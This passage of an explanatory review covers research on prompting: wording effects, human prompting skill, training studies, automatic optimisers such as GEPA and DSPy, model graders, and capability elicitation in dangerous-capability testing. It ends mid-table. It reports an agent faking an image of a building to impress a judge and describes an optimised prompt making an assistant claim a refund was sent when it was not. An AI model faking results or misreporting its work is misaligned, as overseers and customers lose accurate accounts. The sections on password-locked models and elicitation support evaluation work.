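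This was a small study, and the people who ran the prompts also scored the responses, so the size of the gain is doubtful. It also didn't test the additions separately, and the Wharton results suggest that the role contributed little. But some improvement is plausible, because a model can't plan a holiday within a budget it hasn't been given.

Stating the task and its context is therefore still worthwhile on any model, as is specifying the form of the answer, especially when a program has to read it. Examples can convey a standard that is hard to put into words, but the experiments at Apple and by Xie and colleagues showed that they don't always help, so a prompt writer should try them and keep them if they do. Politeness, threats, tips and expert personas add no information about the task, and none of them has a dependable effect on accuracy.

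Most of these experiments used questions with known answers or rules that a program could check, but much real work has neither. There are many good replies to an angry customer, and a good reply depends partly on tone, which a persona does change. A persona that doesn't raise scores on a physics exam might still improve the refund assistant. To find out, the shop would need people to compare replies written with and without the persona, without knowing which were which.

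## Experiments on people's prompting skill

Researchers wrote the prompts in the experiments on wording, so those results don't show whether some people get better output than others from the same model, or whether training helps. To find out, experimenters have to give many people the same task and measure what each produces. This is slow and expensive, and most studies are small. In the largest, researchers paid thousands of people to make pictures.

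### How much of an upgrade comes from the user

When a better model replaces an old one, results can improve for two reasons. The new model may do more with the same prompt, and people may write different prompts once they see what it can do. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, separated these effects in two experiments, for which they preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses. They analyzed nearly 37,000 prompts from 3,750 people recruited online.

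In December 2023, researchers showed each participant one of 15 pictures and asked them to copy it as closely as possible using an image generator. Each participant was randomly assigned either DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which. They had up to 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and earned $4 plus an $8 bonus if their best image was in the top fifth. The generator had no memory of earlier attempts, so every prompt had to work on its own. Because the same prompt gives a different picture each time, the researchers generated ten images from each prompt, used a program to measure how similar each image was to the target, and averaged the results.

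People using DALL-E 3 got about 0.19 standard deviations closer to the target and wrote prompts that were 24% longer. The share of nouns and adjectives stayed the same, which suggests that the extra words were description rather than padding.

The researchers then ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. The people who wrote them had never seen what DALL-E 3 could do, so any improvement came from the model alone. This improvement made up 51% of the total gain. Prompts from people who had worked with DALL-E 3 did better still on that model, which accounted for another 48%. (The researchers estimated the two parts separately, so they don't add up to exactly 100%.) The longer prompts brought no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, so the added detail helped only when the model could use it.

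In mid-2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with a more open task, designing a logo. One brief was for a family-owned brewery in Vermont and required a pine tree, hops and barley. Since there was no target to match, a language model made nearly 21 million comparisons between pairs of designs, and the researchers converted the wins and losses into scores. People again wrote longer prompts for DALL-E 3, but this time the image model accounted for 92.7% of the gain and better prompts for 7.2%, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

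Jahani and colleagues conclude that adapting prompts matters most when the goal is fixed. This is plausible, but the percentages exaggerate the contrast between the tasks. Better prompts raised scores by about 0.09 standard deviations in the copying task and 0.04 in the logo task, while the new model itself raised them by about 0.10 and 0.53. The users' share of the logo gain was therefore small mostly because the new model was so much better at logos. This comparison is rough because the two tasks used different scoring scales.

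The logo scores are also less certain. The researchers asked people to judge about 19,000 pairs of logos, but the judges disagreed so much that their verdicts couldn't be used to check the language model's. If people can't agree on which logo is better, a modest benefit from better prompts would be hard to detect.

The experiments cover only the upgrade from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3, two old image models that OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023. The results show that users can contribute a substantial part of an improvement, but the figure of one half is weak evidence of how much they would contribute to the next upgrade of a chatbot.

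### What a better model does to the gap between users

To predict who gains from an upgrade, Jahani and colleagues use a simple formula for the quality of a result:

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Here θ is the model's capacity to turn prompts into good output, s is the user's skill and x is the effort spent on the prompt. Quality rises towards a ceiling of 1, and each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. If a unit of effort costs k, a sensible user stops when one more unit would add less than k to the quality. At that point the shortfall from perfection, e^(−θsx), equals k/(θs), so the user ends up with:

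Q* = 1 − k/(θs)

If k is 0.05, two users with skills of 0.4 and 0.8 reach 0.75 and 0.875 with a model of capacity 0.5, a gap of 12.5 points on a 100-point scale. With a model of capacity 1, they reach 0.875 and about 0.94, a gap of 6.25 points. The less skilled user gains more because their results had more room to improve.

The researchers also prove that the two parts of an upgrade, the better model and the users' change in effort, have opposite effects on the gap between users. If both users kept their effort unchanged, the better model would narrow the gap to less than 5 points. Once they adjust their effort, the gap widens again to 6.25, in this example because both try less hard and the less skilled user loses more as a result. Whenever effort is only a small burden, as the researchers assume, the formula implies that people put less effort into prompts for a better model. The participants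 instead wrote longer prompts, so the formula is a rather poor description of how people adapt. The researchers offer it only as an illustration, and for open-ended tasks they use another version, in which both parts narrow the gap.

The main prediction did hold. In the copying task, where a perfect copy scores 1, the upgrade raised the lowest scores by about 0.022 and the highest by about 0.010. Logo scores followed the same pattern. The model itself narrowed the gap between low and high scores, and there was no clear sign that changes in prompting widened or narrowed it.

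### When software rewrites the prompt

If users contribute part of the gain by adapting their prompts, software might do the adapting for them. A third group in each experiment used DALL-E 3 with its normal setting, in which GPT-4 rewrites every prompt before the image model receives it. The participants didn't know about the rewriting.

In the copying task, rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of the better model. GPT-4 was given the user's words but not the target picture, and it often added details that the picture didn't contain. In the logo task, where an invented detail could do little harm, rewriting made no significant difference.

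Hidden prompt rewriting may also make it harder for people to improve at prompting. According to *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, it can keep users from discovering useful ways of working with a model. Someone who changes one word and gets a different picture can't tell whether the new word or the rewriter caused the change.

### Four attempts at training

The picture-makers learned by trial and error, without lessons. Four smaller studies tested whether teaching helps, and two of them assigned people to groups at random. *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared practice in stating requirements with ordinary lessons in prompt engineering. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (Tran, Marwan and Price, 2026) compared a lesson on prompting with one on reading code.

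The other two studies had no untrained comparison group. *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering* (Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested journalists before and after a workshop. *Prompt Coach* (Mehra, Singi and colleagues, 2026) tested software developers before and after they practised with an AI tutor.

| Study | Participants | Training | Comparison | What the researchers scored | Result |
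|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 30 novices | Practice in stating requirements | Random groups | The prompt's requirements and the model's output, averaged | Gains of 20% with this training and 1% with ordinary lessons |
| Tran and colleagues | 55 engineering students | 45-minute lesson with practice | Groups randomised by session | Whether the model's code passed tests | Gains of 10.8 points with the lesson and 1.1 without |
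| Bashardoust and colleagues | 29 journalists | Two-hour workshop | Before and after | Experts' and readers' ratings of finished posts | Experts' scores rose for one topic and fell for the other |
| Mehra and colleagues | 15 developers | 60 minutes with an AI tutor | Before and after | Prompts only, marked by a model | Average score rose from 63.0 to 71.7 out of 100 |

Novices in Ma and colleagues' study had to use examples to work out what a small application did, then write a prompt that would recreate it. One application was a travel adviser that began its answers with a one-line summary. One group trained with software that pointed out missing or wrong requirements. If a learner writing a prompt for Tetris swapped the rows and columns of the board, the software could build the faulty game and show it. The other group learned standard prompting advice.

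Half of the score was the share of an expert's requirements that the prompt stated correctly, which is what the training taught. The other half was the share of wanted features that appeared in GPT-4o's output, which the researchers graded by hand. Prompts with better requirements tended to produce better output, so the training probably improved the output too. In pilot tests with ten people, novices averaged 28% on these tasks while experts got full marks, which suggests a real difference in skill, though the sample was tiny. The task was also easier than much real work, because somebody had already settled the requirements.

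Tran and colleagues had the cleanest measure of output. Students saw only examples of what a function should take in and return, such as a list of numbers and the same list with some removed. They described the function in words, a model wrote the code, and a program tested it. The lesson taught students to specify the input, the output, the steps between them and any unusual cases. The estimated gain from the lesson was about three-quarters of a problem out of eight, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about one and a half problems. The lesson probably helped, but it may have had no effect. The students who took it had also practised on exercises like those in the test, so some of their gain may have come from familiarity with the format.

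Students' confidence rose much more than their scores. On a 100-point scale, those who took the prompting lesson became 35.4 points more confident about working with language models. Those who spent the 45 minutes learning to read code became 21.9 points more confident, although their prompting barely improved. Self-reported confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether training worked.

The journalists' results support this. Each used ChatGPT-3.5 to write a post of up to 280 characters about one medical article before the workshop and another afterwards, with half getting the articles in the opposite order. Four experts, who did not know which posts came after the training, deducted points for errors and added points for depth. The average score rose from −1.31 to −0.69 for posts about an article on psychiatric hospital care and fell from 0.13 to −0.62 for those about an article on gun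 violence, so the changes roughly cancel out. The paper's text calls both changes non-significant, but its table of results gives p-values below 0.05 for both.

After the workshop, 21 of the 29 journalists refined their prompts step by step, up from 16, and they rated their own expertise a little higher. But the 285 ordinary readers who rated the posts saw little difference on most measures. Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that the training may have suited the psychiatric article better, or that the model's output was more cautious on gun violence. The study used only two articles and had no untrained group, so they can't tell, and practice or tiredness could also have affected the second post.

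Prompt Coach, a tutor that Mehra and colleagues built at the consultancy Accenture, teaches by asking developers questions about their prompts. If a prompt doesn't cover empty lists, for example, the tutor might ask what the program should do with one. After an hour, scores had risen most for stating constraints and handling errors, and had not risen for clarity, which was already high. But the researchers graded the prompts with the same model and instructions that the tutor used, so the developers had spent the hour learning to meet the criteria they were graded on. All 15 agreed that their skills had improved, which is quite possible, but the researchers did not measure whether the resulting code was any better.

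Mehra and colleagues also report that years of programming experience hardly predicted the quality of developers' first prompts, with a correlation of 0.11. They take this as a sign that prompting is a separate skill, but with 15 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6.

### Ability alone and ability with AI

A much larger study bears on whether working with AI is a separate skill. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the questions' difficulty together. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between the two:

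P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a person one unit above it has a 73% chance. Accounting for difficulty keeps someone who happens to get easy questions from looking skilled. Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI, and found that they were distinct. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (October 2026) reports that separating the two abilities improves predictive accuracy, and that the improvement is about five times its standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance.

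Help from GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and help from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. People who were good at the problems on their own still did best with AI, but weaker solvers improved the most. The lowest scores also rose most in the picture experiments.

People who were better at working out what others know and think, an ability psychologists call theory of mind, did better when working with AI but not when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann argue that using AI well depends less on special phrases than on judging what information the model has and lacks. A customer who tells the refund assistant that a voucher paid for one of the coats is using this ability, because the assistant may have no other way to find out.

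This is a correlation, and the people who were good at taking another's perspective may have differed in other ways, such as how well they wrote. Riedl and Weidmann also found that the quality of the AI's responses varied with moment-to-moment changes in how much perspective-taking the same person showed. A fixed trait such as education can't explain that, though an easy question might improve both the prompt and the response. The study didn't train anyone in perspective-taking, so it can't show whether training would help.

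### Good answers that users didn't get

In medicine, people can do far worse with a model than the model does alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations, such as a student's sudden, severe headache on a night out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

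When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

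A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with more than 90% of cases when the model received the whole description. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out important information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which did little to prompt the model to suggest other causes.

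The rest of the loss came after the model answered. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions on users' final lists, 38.7% were correct, so users were barely better at picking out the right suggestions than if they had chosen at random. One participant trusted an answer because the AI seemed confident.

The models also made mistakes that weren't the users' fault. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In other conversations, users noticed the model's mistakes and corrected them.

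These failures would have been hard to predict without human participants. The researchers repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. How well they did on a given scenario was unrelated to how well real people did on it. The simulated users in Laban and Hayashi's experiments always supplied all the information eventually, but nine of these 16 real users apparently never did. A shop that tests its assistant only on simulated customers may therefore miss problems that real customers will have.

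Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much better models have since replaced the three they tested. A newer model might ask about missing symptoms or present its suggestions more clearly. The researchers say it is unclear whether better medical knowledge in models would help real users or just widen the gap between the model's knowledge and what people get from it. The 94.9% is also a demanding comparison, because doctors wrote the descriptions and included the details that mattered. Real patients rarely know which details matter, but they can answer questions about their own symptoms, while participants had only a written description to work from.

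### Skill, feedback and time

Riedl and Weidmann found large benefits from AI, while Bean and colleagues found none, but the results don't contradict each other. The medical control group could search the internet, which makes a tougher comparison than people working alone. The tasks and the opportunities to learn also differed. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experience and feedback are crucial to good judgement, and raises the question of whether disappointing results from people working with AI partly reflect how researchers set up their studies. People copying a picture could see how far off they were after every attempt. The medical participants handled at most two scenarios each, so they had little opportunity to learn which answers to trust.

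The experiments make it likely that some people get better results than others from the same model. The part of that skill with the most support is telling the model what it needs to know, and training can improve this for at least a few hours. The medical study shows that judging the response matters too, but the four training studies concentrated on writing prompts.

It is much less clear how long the benefits last. The journalists' experiment lasted a single day, and the developers' sessions about two and a half hours. Neither can show whether working professionals keep what they learn, or whether years of practice still give them an advantage after the model changes. Jahani and colleagues call for studies that follow users over time, because habits that suit one model may hinder users with the next.

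## Human prompt writers compared with automatic optimisers

A prompt optimiser is a program that automatically proposes prompts, scores them against examples and improves them. The software that rewrote the picture-makers' prompts, by contrast, worked without access to the target. When a new model makes people's prompting habits out of date, a company can run the optimiser again. If that works well enough, companies may not need a specialist to write prompts.

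### How an optimiser works

The first widely known optimiser, APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer, 2022), showed a model some inputs with their correct outputs, asked it to guess the instruction behind them, and kept the guesses that scored best. OPRO (2023) showed the model earlier prompts with their scores and asked for a better one. With DSPy, a developer describes a program as a series of steps, and the software searches for good examples and instructions for each step. These methods learned mainly from scores, which don't show why a response failed.

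GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, also uses the transcripts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a procedure that would go like this for the shop's refund assistant:

1. Divide the examples into a practice set and a selection set, and score the starting prompt on the selection set.
2. Choose a prompt to revise. At first there is only one.
3. Run it on a few practice examples, and save the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as "paid before checking identity".
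4. Give all this to a model, which works out what in the prompt led to the failures and writes a revised version.
5. Run the revised prompt on the same few examples, and discard it if it does no better.
6. If it does better, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
7. Go back to step 2 until the budget of runs is used up, then return the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

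A search that always revises the prompt with the best average score tends to get stuck on one idea. One prompt might handle vouchers best while another, with a lower average, handles identity checks best. GEPA therefore keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one selection example, unless another prompt does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. It then picks one at random to revise, favouring prompts that lead on many examples. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

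Across six tasks, including competition maths and questions that require searching several documents, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9 on Qwen3 8B and from 53.0 to 65.2 on GPT-4.1 Mini. It used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per task on Qwen. Agrawal and colleagues compared it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. GRPO used 24,000 runs per task and gained only 3.7 points on average, though it beat GEPA 38 to 32 on one of the maths tests. GEPA used most of its runs to score candidates, and newer optimisers such as *AdaGEPA* (2026) and *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) are designed to make the search more efficient.

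But the starting prompts were very bare. One read "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's version added an instruction to look for whatever the first search had missed. For example, if the summary gave the population of one parish and the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region. A competent prompt writer would probably have included some of this from the start, so these gains don't show that GEPA beats a specialist.

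### Tests against prompts written by people

In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) compared a manual prompt with automatic optimisers. They tested two newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, on 500 questions about documents and 250 maths problems that the optimisers had not seen. They also tested SkillOpt, which edits a separate page of advice for the model instead of the prompt. The document score measures how far the words of the answer overlap with the correct one, and the maths score is the percentage of correct answers.

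| Task and model | One-line prompt | Manual prompt | GEPA | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, DeepSeek | 81.5 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 75.3 |
| Documents, Qwen | 82.2 | 79.7 | 82.2 | 78.9 |
| Maths, DeepSeek | 85.2 | 87.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
| Maths, Qwen | 82.8 | 86.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 |

GEPA clearly beat the one-line prompt at maths with both models. It also scored 3.6 points above the manual prompt with both, but the evidence for this is weaker. On the document questions, no prompt beat the one-line prompt, and the manual prompt did slightly but significantly worse. For Qwen, GEPA returned the prompt it had started with.

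The document questions came from HotpotQA, the benchmark on which GEPA had raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 38 to 69. The system GEPA optimised had to find the documents itself, whereas Giummarra and colleagues supplied ten paragraphs with each question, so there was probably much less for a better prompt to improve.

Some of the maths gain came from writing answers in the form the grader expected. GEPA's prompt for DeepSeek included instructions to print only the final answer, give exact values instead of decimals, and write multiple-choice answers in a particular form. Giummarra and colleagues attribute most of the DeepSeek gain to changes like these rather than to better mathematics.

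An optimiser can also be misled by luck, like the engineer who picks the best of ten versions. If none of k candidates is really better than the starting prompt, the best of them will still appear to be better by roughly:

(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

Here n is the number of selection examples, and σ is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference in score between a candidate and the starting prompt. For SkillOpt on the document questions with DeepSeek, σ was 0.323, n was 100 and k was 20, so luck could produce an apparent gain of about 7.9 points. SkillOpt accepted an edit that gained 0.8 points. The edit told the model to include qualifying phrases in its answers, and it lowered the score on unseen questions by 6.2 points. On Qwen, an edit that gained 15.6 points on the selection examples lowered the score on unseen questions by 3.2 points, so even a large gain during the search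 needs to be checked on held-out examples.

Optimisers help less when they start from a good manual prompt. In a pilot by Giummarra and colleagues, neither GEPA nor SkillOpt improved a hand-tuned prompt. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) ran GEPA on manual prompts for a model that reviews another model's use of tools, and reported gains of only 1.5 and 2.8 points on two parts of a test. The prompts also grew from 358 tokens to 1,599, which raises the cost of every request.

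### Twenty hours of prompting against DSPy

The best-documented contest between an expert prompt engineer and an optimiser is a case study in *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff et al., 2024). The engineer was the paper's lead author and had written a widely used guide to prompting. The task was to decide whether posts from an online forum for people with suicidal thoughts showed "entrapment", the feeling of being in an unbearable situation with no way out. Two trained people had labelled 221 posts. The engineer worked with 121 of them, and the other 100 were for the final test.

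The engineer spent about 20 hours on the task, in 47 recorded steps. The first model kept offering mental health advice instead of a label, so the engineer switched to another version of GPT-4. Most of the remaining steps went on trying different prompting techniques. Each prompt received an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that really showed entrapment) with recall (the share of posts showing entrapment that the model flagged):

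F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Prompt | F1 on the engineer's posts |
|---|---|
| A description of entrapment | 0.40 |
| The description and ten labelled examples | 0.45 |
| The description, an email about the project (pasted twice by accident) and an instruction to count only explicit statements | 0.44 |
| The same, with ten examples that included written reasoning | 0.53 |
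| The best prompt with the email pasted only once | 0.45 |
| The best prompt with different names in the email | 0.45 |

Nobody could explain why pasting the email twice or changing the names in it should matter. Chance may partly explain it, since F1 could change by up to 0.04 when the engineer reran the same prompt.

Schulhoff and colleagues then gave the description of entrapment to DSPy, which searched for good examples to put in the prompt. After 16 iterations, its best prompt scored 0.548 on the 100 test posts, much better than the engineer's prompts did on the same posts. They tested one DSPy prompt unchanged and another with slight manual changes, and concluded that automation combined with human revision worked best. They don't report how long DSPy took, though it presumably needed far less than 20 hours of human work.

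The winning prompt still scored poorly. On 100 posts, it found 20 of the 21 that showed entrapment (a recall of 0.952) but wrongly flagged another 32 (a precision of 0.385). Flagging every post would have scored 0.35.

The study shows that an optimiser can beat an experienced prompt engineer on a difficult task, given labelled examples. It can't show how often this happens, because it covered one engineer and one task, with only 21 posts to find in the test. DSPy also ran on a different version of GPT-4 from the one the engineer had switched to, which may explain some of the difference. Another expert might have written a better prompt in five hours, or never reached 0.53.

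### Do optimisers replace the specialist?

The case for replacing the specialist with an optimiser is fairly strong when the job is finding the right wording. An optimiser can test hundreds of revisions and read every failed transcript, while the prompt writers in IBM's logs left themselves little time to read even one response. It can also add subject knowledge to a prompt. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that GEPA's prompts moved from telling a model what to do towards coaching it in how to do it, and began to mention specific techniques from algebra and physics. Optimised prompts can also help a different model. Those that GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

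Using an optimiser is also getting easier. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a general-purpose AI assistant, includes a plain-English request for the assistant to run the GEPA procedure on a data file. Vu and Oppenlaender's expectation of fewer prompt-engineering jobs looks reasonable on this evidence.

The usual reply is that an optimiser needs examples, a measurable goal and a trustworthy grader, all of which people have to supply. Giummarra and colleagues gave their optimisers up to 250 questions with known answers for each task. DSPy relied on labels from two trained people. The shop has plenty of customer messages, but somebody must still decide the right response to each.

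The entrapment study shows how much the goal matters. The best manual prompt included the engineer's instruction to count only explicit statements, but clinical experts who looked at the posts found that people often express entrapment indirectly. The engineer and DSPy both optimised F1, which Schulhoff and colleagues acknowledge was a doubtful goal because it gives false alarms and missed cases equal weight, when missing someone at risk is probably worse. Finding these problems took people who understood what the labels were for, and more hours of prompting or a better optimiser would not have revealed them.

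An optimiser optimises for whatever the score rewards. To show this, Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score and had GEPA look for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini worse at competition maths without removing any information the model needed. GEPA surrounded the instruction on how to format the answer with trivia, such as that honey never spoils. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model printed that instruction's placeholder instead of an answer. A red-teamer might find this useful, but a company that had set a bad goal by mistake might not notice that its optimiser was working towards it.

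### Can a model do the grading?

The reply is weaker if models can take over the human part. A model can already invent test cases and draft criteria, so the reply depends largely on whether it can also judge the results. Most benchmarks don't test this because, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch*, they are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. The maths and document questions on which researchers have tested GEPA are also easy to grade.

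Model graders have judged freelance work badly. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the Center for AI Safety had people compare AI agents' work with professionals' on 240 paid projects, in fields such as architecture and animation, then tried a model as the judge. The model scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its 3D model was flawed. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file in the right software, which current agents do poorly.

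The model judge still ranked the agents correctly, and an optimiser only has to identify the better of two prompts. Random grading errors have a limited effect on that comparison. Suppose prompt A handles 85% of refund requests correctly and prompt B 91.7%, and the grader gets one verdict in ten wrong, whether the response was good or bad. The gap between the prompts shrinks from 6.7 points to about 5.3, but B still scores higher if there are enough cases.

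Consistent errors are much more dangerous because an optimiser can exploit them. If the grader reads only the transcript, a prompt that makes the assistant write "I've sent your refund" without sending it will score well, and the optimiser will keep it. The faked building is the same kind of failure. A judge that ranks a few agents correctly could still reward a prompt that encourages such tricks.

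Models may also favour their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. This bias may matter less when an optimiser compares two outputs from the same model, since both would benefit from it. It matters more when a company is deciding whether the best prompt is good enough to replace a person, or wants replies that sound less like a model's.

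Judging research ideas is harder still, because there is no file or answer to check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which one experienced researchers had preferred. Across 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Most models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, were close to the 50% expected by chance, although those two were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

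With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even Fable 5's result could be close to chance. One commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. Better elicitation might therefore raise the scores.

Human graders are imperfect too. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed on only an estimated 53% of preferences. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 77% by having them discuss their disagreements, then keeping only judgements made with strong confidence and pairs with clearly different scores. A company that replaces its model grader with one hurried employee may gain very little in close cases.

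The reply therefore holds best where quality depends on judgement or where checking the work takes skills that models lack. Where code can check the result, such as whether a refund went to the right customer, people mainly need to define the rule and supply the cases, and an optimiser can do most of the prompt writing. To check the tone of replies to angry customers, the shop could have several people grade a sample blind and compare their grades with the model grader's. It should repeat the check after optimisation, because a grader that was accurate on ordinary replies may fail on replies from a prompt tuned over thousands of runs to score well with it.

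## Measuring what a model can do: the effect of elicitation effort

A company that runs a prompt optimiser wants good results from its product. People who test models for dangerous capabilities also search for good prompts, but they want to know the most that anyone could get the model to do. If they search badly, the model looks weaker than it is, and its developer may release it with too few safeguards.

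### Why a test score is a lower bound

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) counts a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it respond well to a representative range of inputs for the task. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. In a test of translating French words, for example, the prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French-English dictionary.

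An evaluator can try only some of the reasonable prompts. Leaving aside luck and grading errors:

best score with the prompts tried ≤ best score with any reasonable prompt

More elicitation effort can bring a model's measured performance closer to its actual capability, but nobody knows how large the gap is. Tools, scaffolds and further training can raise performance beyond what any prompt achieves alone. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved models about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

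### METR's procedure

In 2024, METR published guidelines for estimating what a model could do with a moderate amount of extra elicitation, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work. The evaluator improves the set-up on one group of tasks, the development set, and takes the final score from another, the test set. To find out whether a model can settle complicated refund disputes, the evaluator would go through these steps:

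1. Do basic elicitation. Train the model to follow instructions and use tools. Give it the best available scaffold, with at least room to reason, a command line and a way to manage long tasks. If there are several versions, use the one that performs best.
2. Sort the failures on the development set. "Spurious" failures have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks, as when the model waits for a human approval that will never come. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when it misunderstands a technical concept. "Tradeoffs" have a fix that may cause trouble elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long dispute, but might make more mistakes on others if it checked less.
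3. Make a further effort. Fix every spurious failure, and try to reduce the others with training or a better scaffold. Stop after dealing with all the major types, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing.
4. Run the test set. After a spurious failure, fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Real failures remain failures.
5. Look for warning signs. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on the same task may mean that its instructions are ambiguous or that a lucky guess can score well. A much better result on the development set suggests that the improvements suit only those tasks.
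6. Write a report. Explain each failed run, and declare that you know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. Also declare that any safety margin is large enough to cover what the model might do with more elicitation, scale or time.

Suppose the model settles 22 of 40 test disputes, or 55%. If six of the 18 failures are spurious and the evaluator counts them as successes, the score rises to 70%. METR also allows evaluators to treat tradeoffs as spurious, and if five of the remaining failures are tradeoffs, the score rises to 82.5%. The way evaluators sort failures can therefore change the score a great deal, and METR wants a third party to be able to check the sorting against the transcripts. One test for failures of behaviour is whether an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct them.

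Counting a spurious failure as a success probably overstates the model's ability a little, because the model might get the refund wrong even if it didn't wait for approval. Overstating is the safer mistake when the capability is dangerous. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way. It suggested checking the declarations afterwards by asking another team to try to beat the score.

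METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) illustrates some of this in practice. A model's time horizon is roughly the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take humans. METR mostly uses two general scaffolds. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, copies of the model propose and rate several actions, and the scaffold carries out the one rated best.

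METR tested whether it was underestimating models by not using the coding scaffolds Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for them. When it repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct 50.7% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe 14.5% of the time with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. METR also read transcripts of tasks on which the specialised scaffolds had done unusually badly, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks.

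METR bases its judgements of risk on more than scores. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it also relied on the model's reasoning traces and on what OpenAI said about elicitation and the capabilities it expected. An outside evaluator with a few weeks may have no better way to learn what the developer has already tried, but its conclusion then depends partly on what the developer says.

### The UK checklist

The AI Security Institute has a checklist that treats elicitation as an experiment. Researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot and keep test data out of the work of improving the set-up. They share both positive and negative results, so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts. The checklist also includes fixing glaring failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly, and trying every prompting technique that might help.

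The institute also uses elicitation to imitate particular kinds of attacker. An amateur may lack the expertise to write a good prompt or judge the answer, while a well-funded group could pay for many copies of a model to work together. A model may therefore have a separate useful score for each kind.

### How much the scaffold matters

METR compared scaffolds that all worked fairly well. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger differences between scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Five models each attempted 139 questions three times with each of three scaffolds: a standard ReAct loop, a planner-actor-rater that split planning, acting and judging the answer into separate roles, and a planner-executor that wrote a complete plan before using any tools.

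This table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 86 harder questions, leaving out runs affected by a technical fault:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
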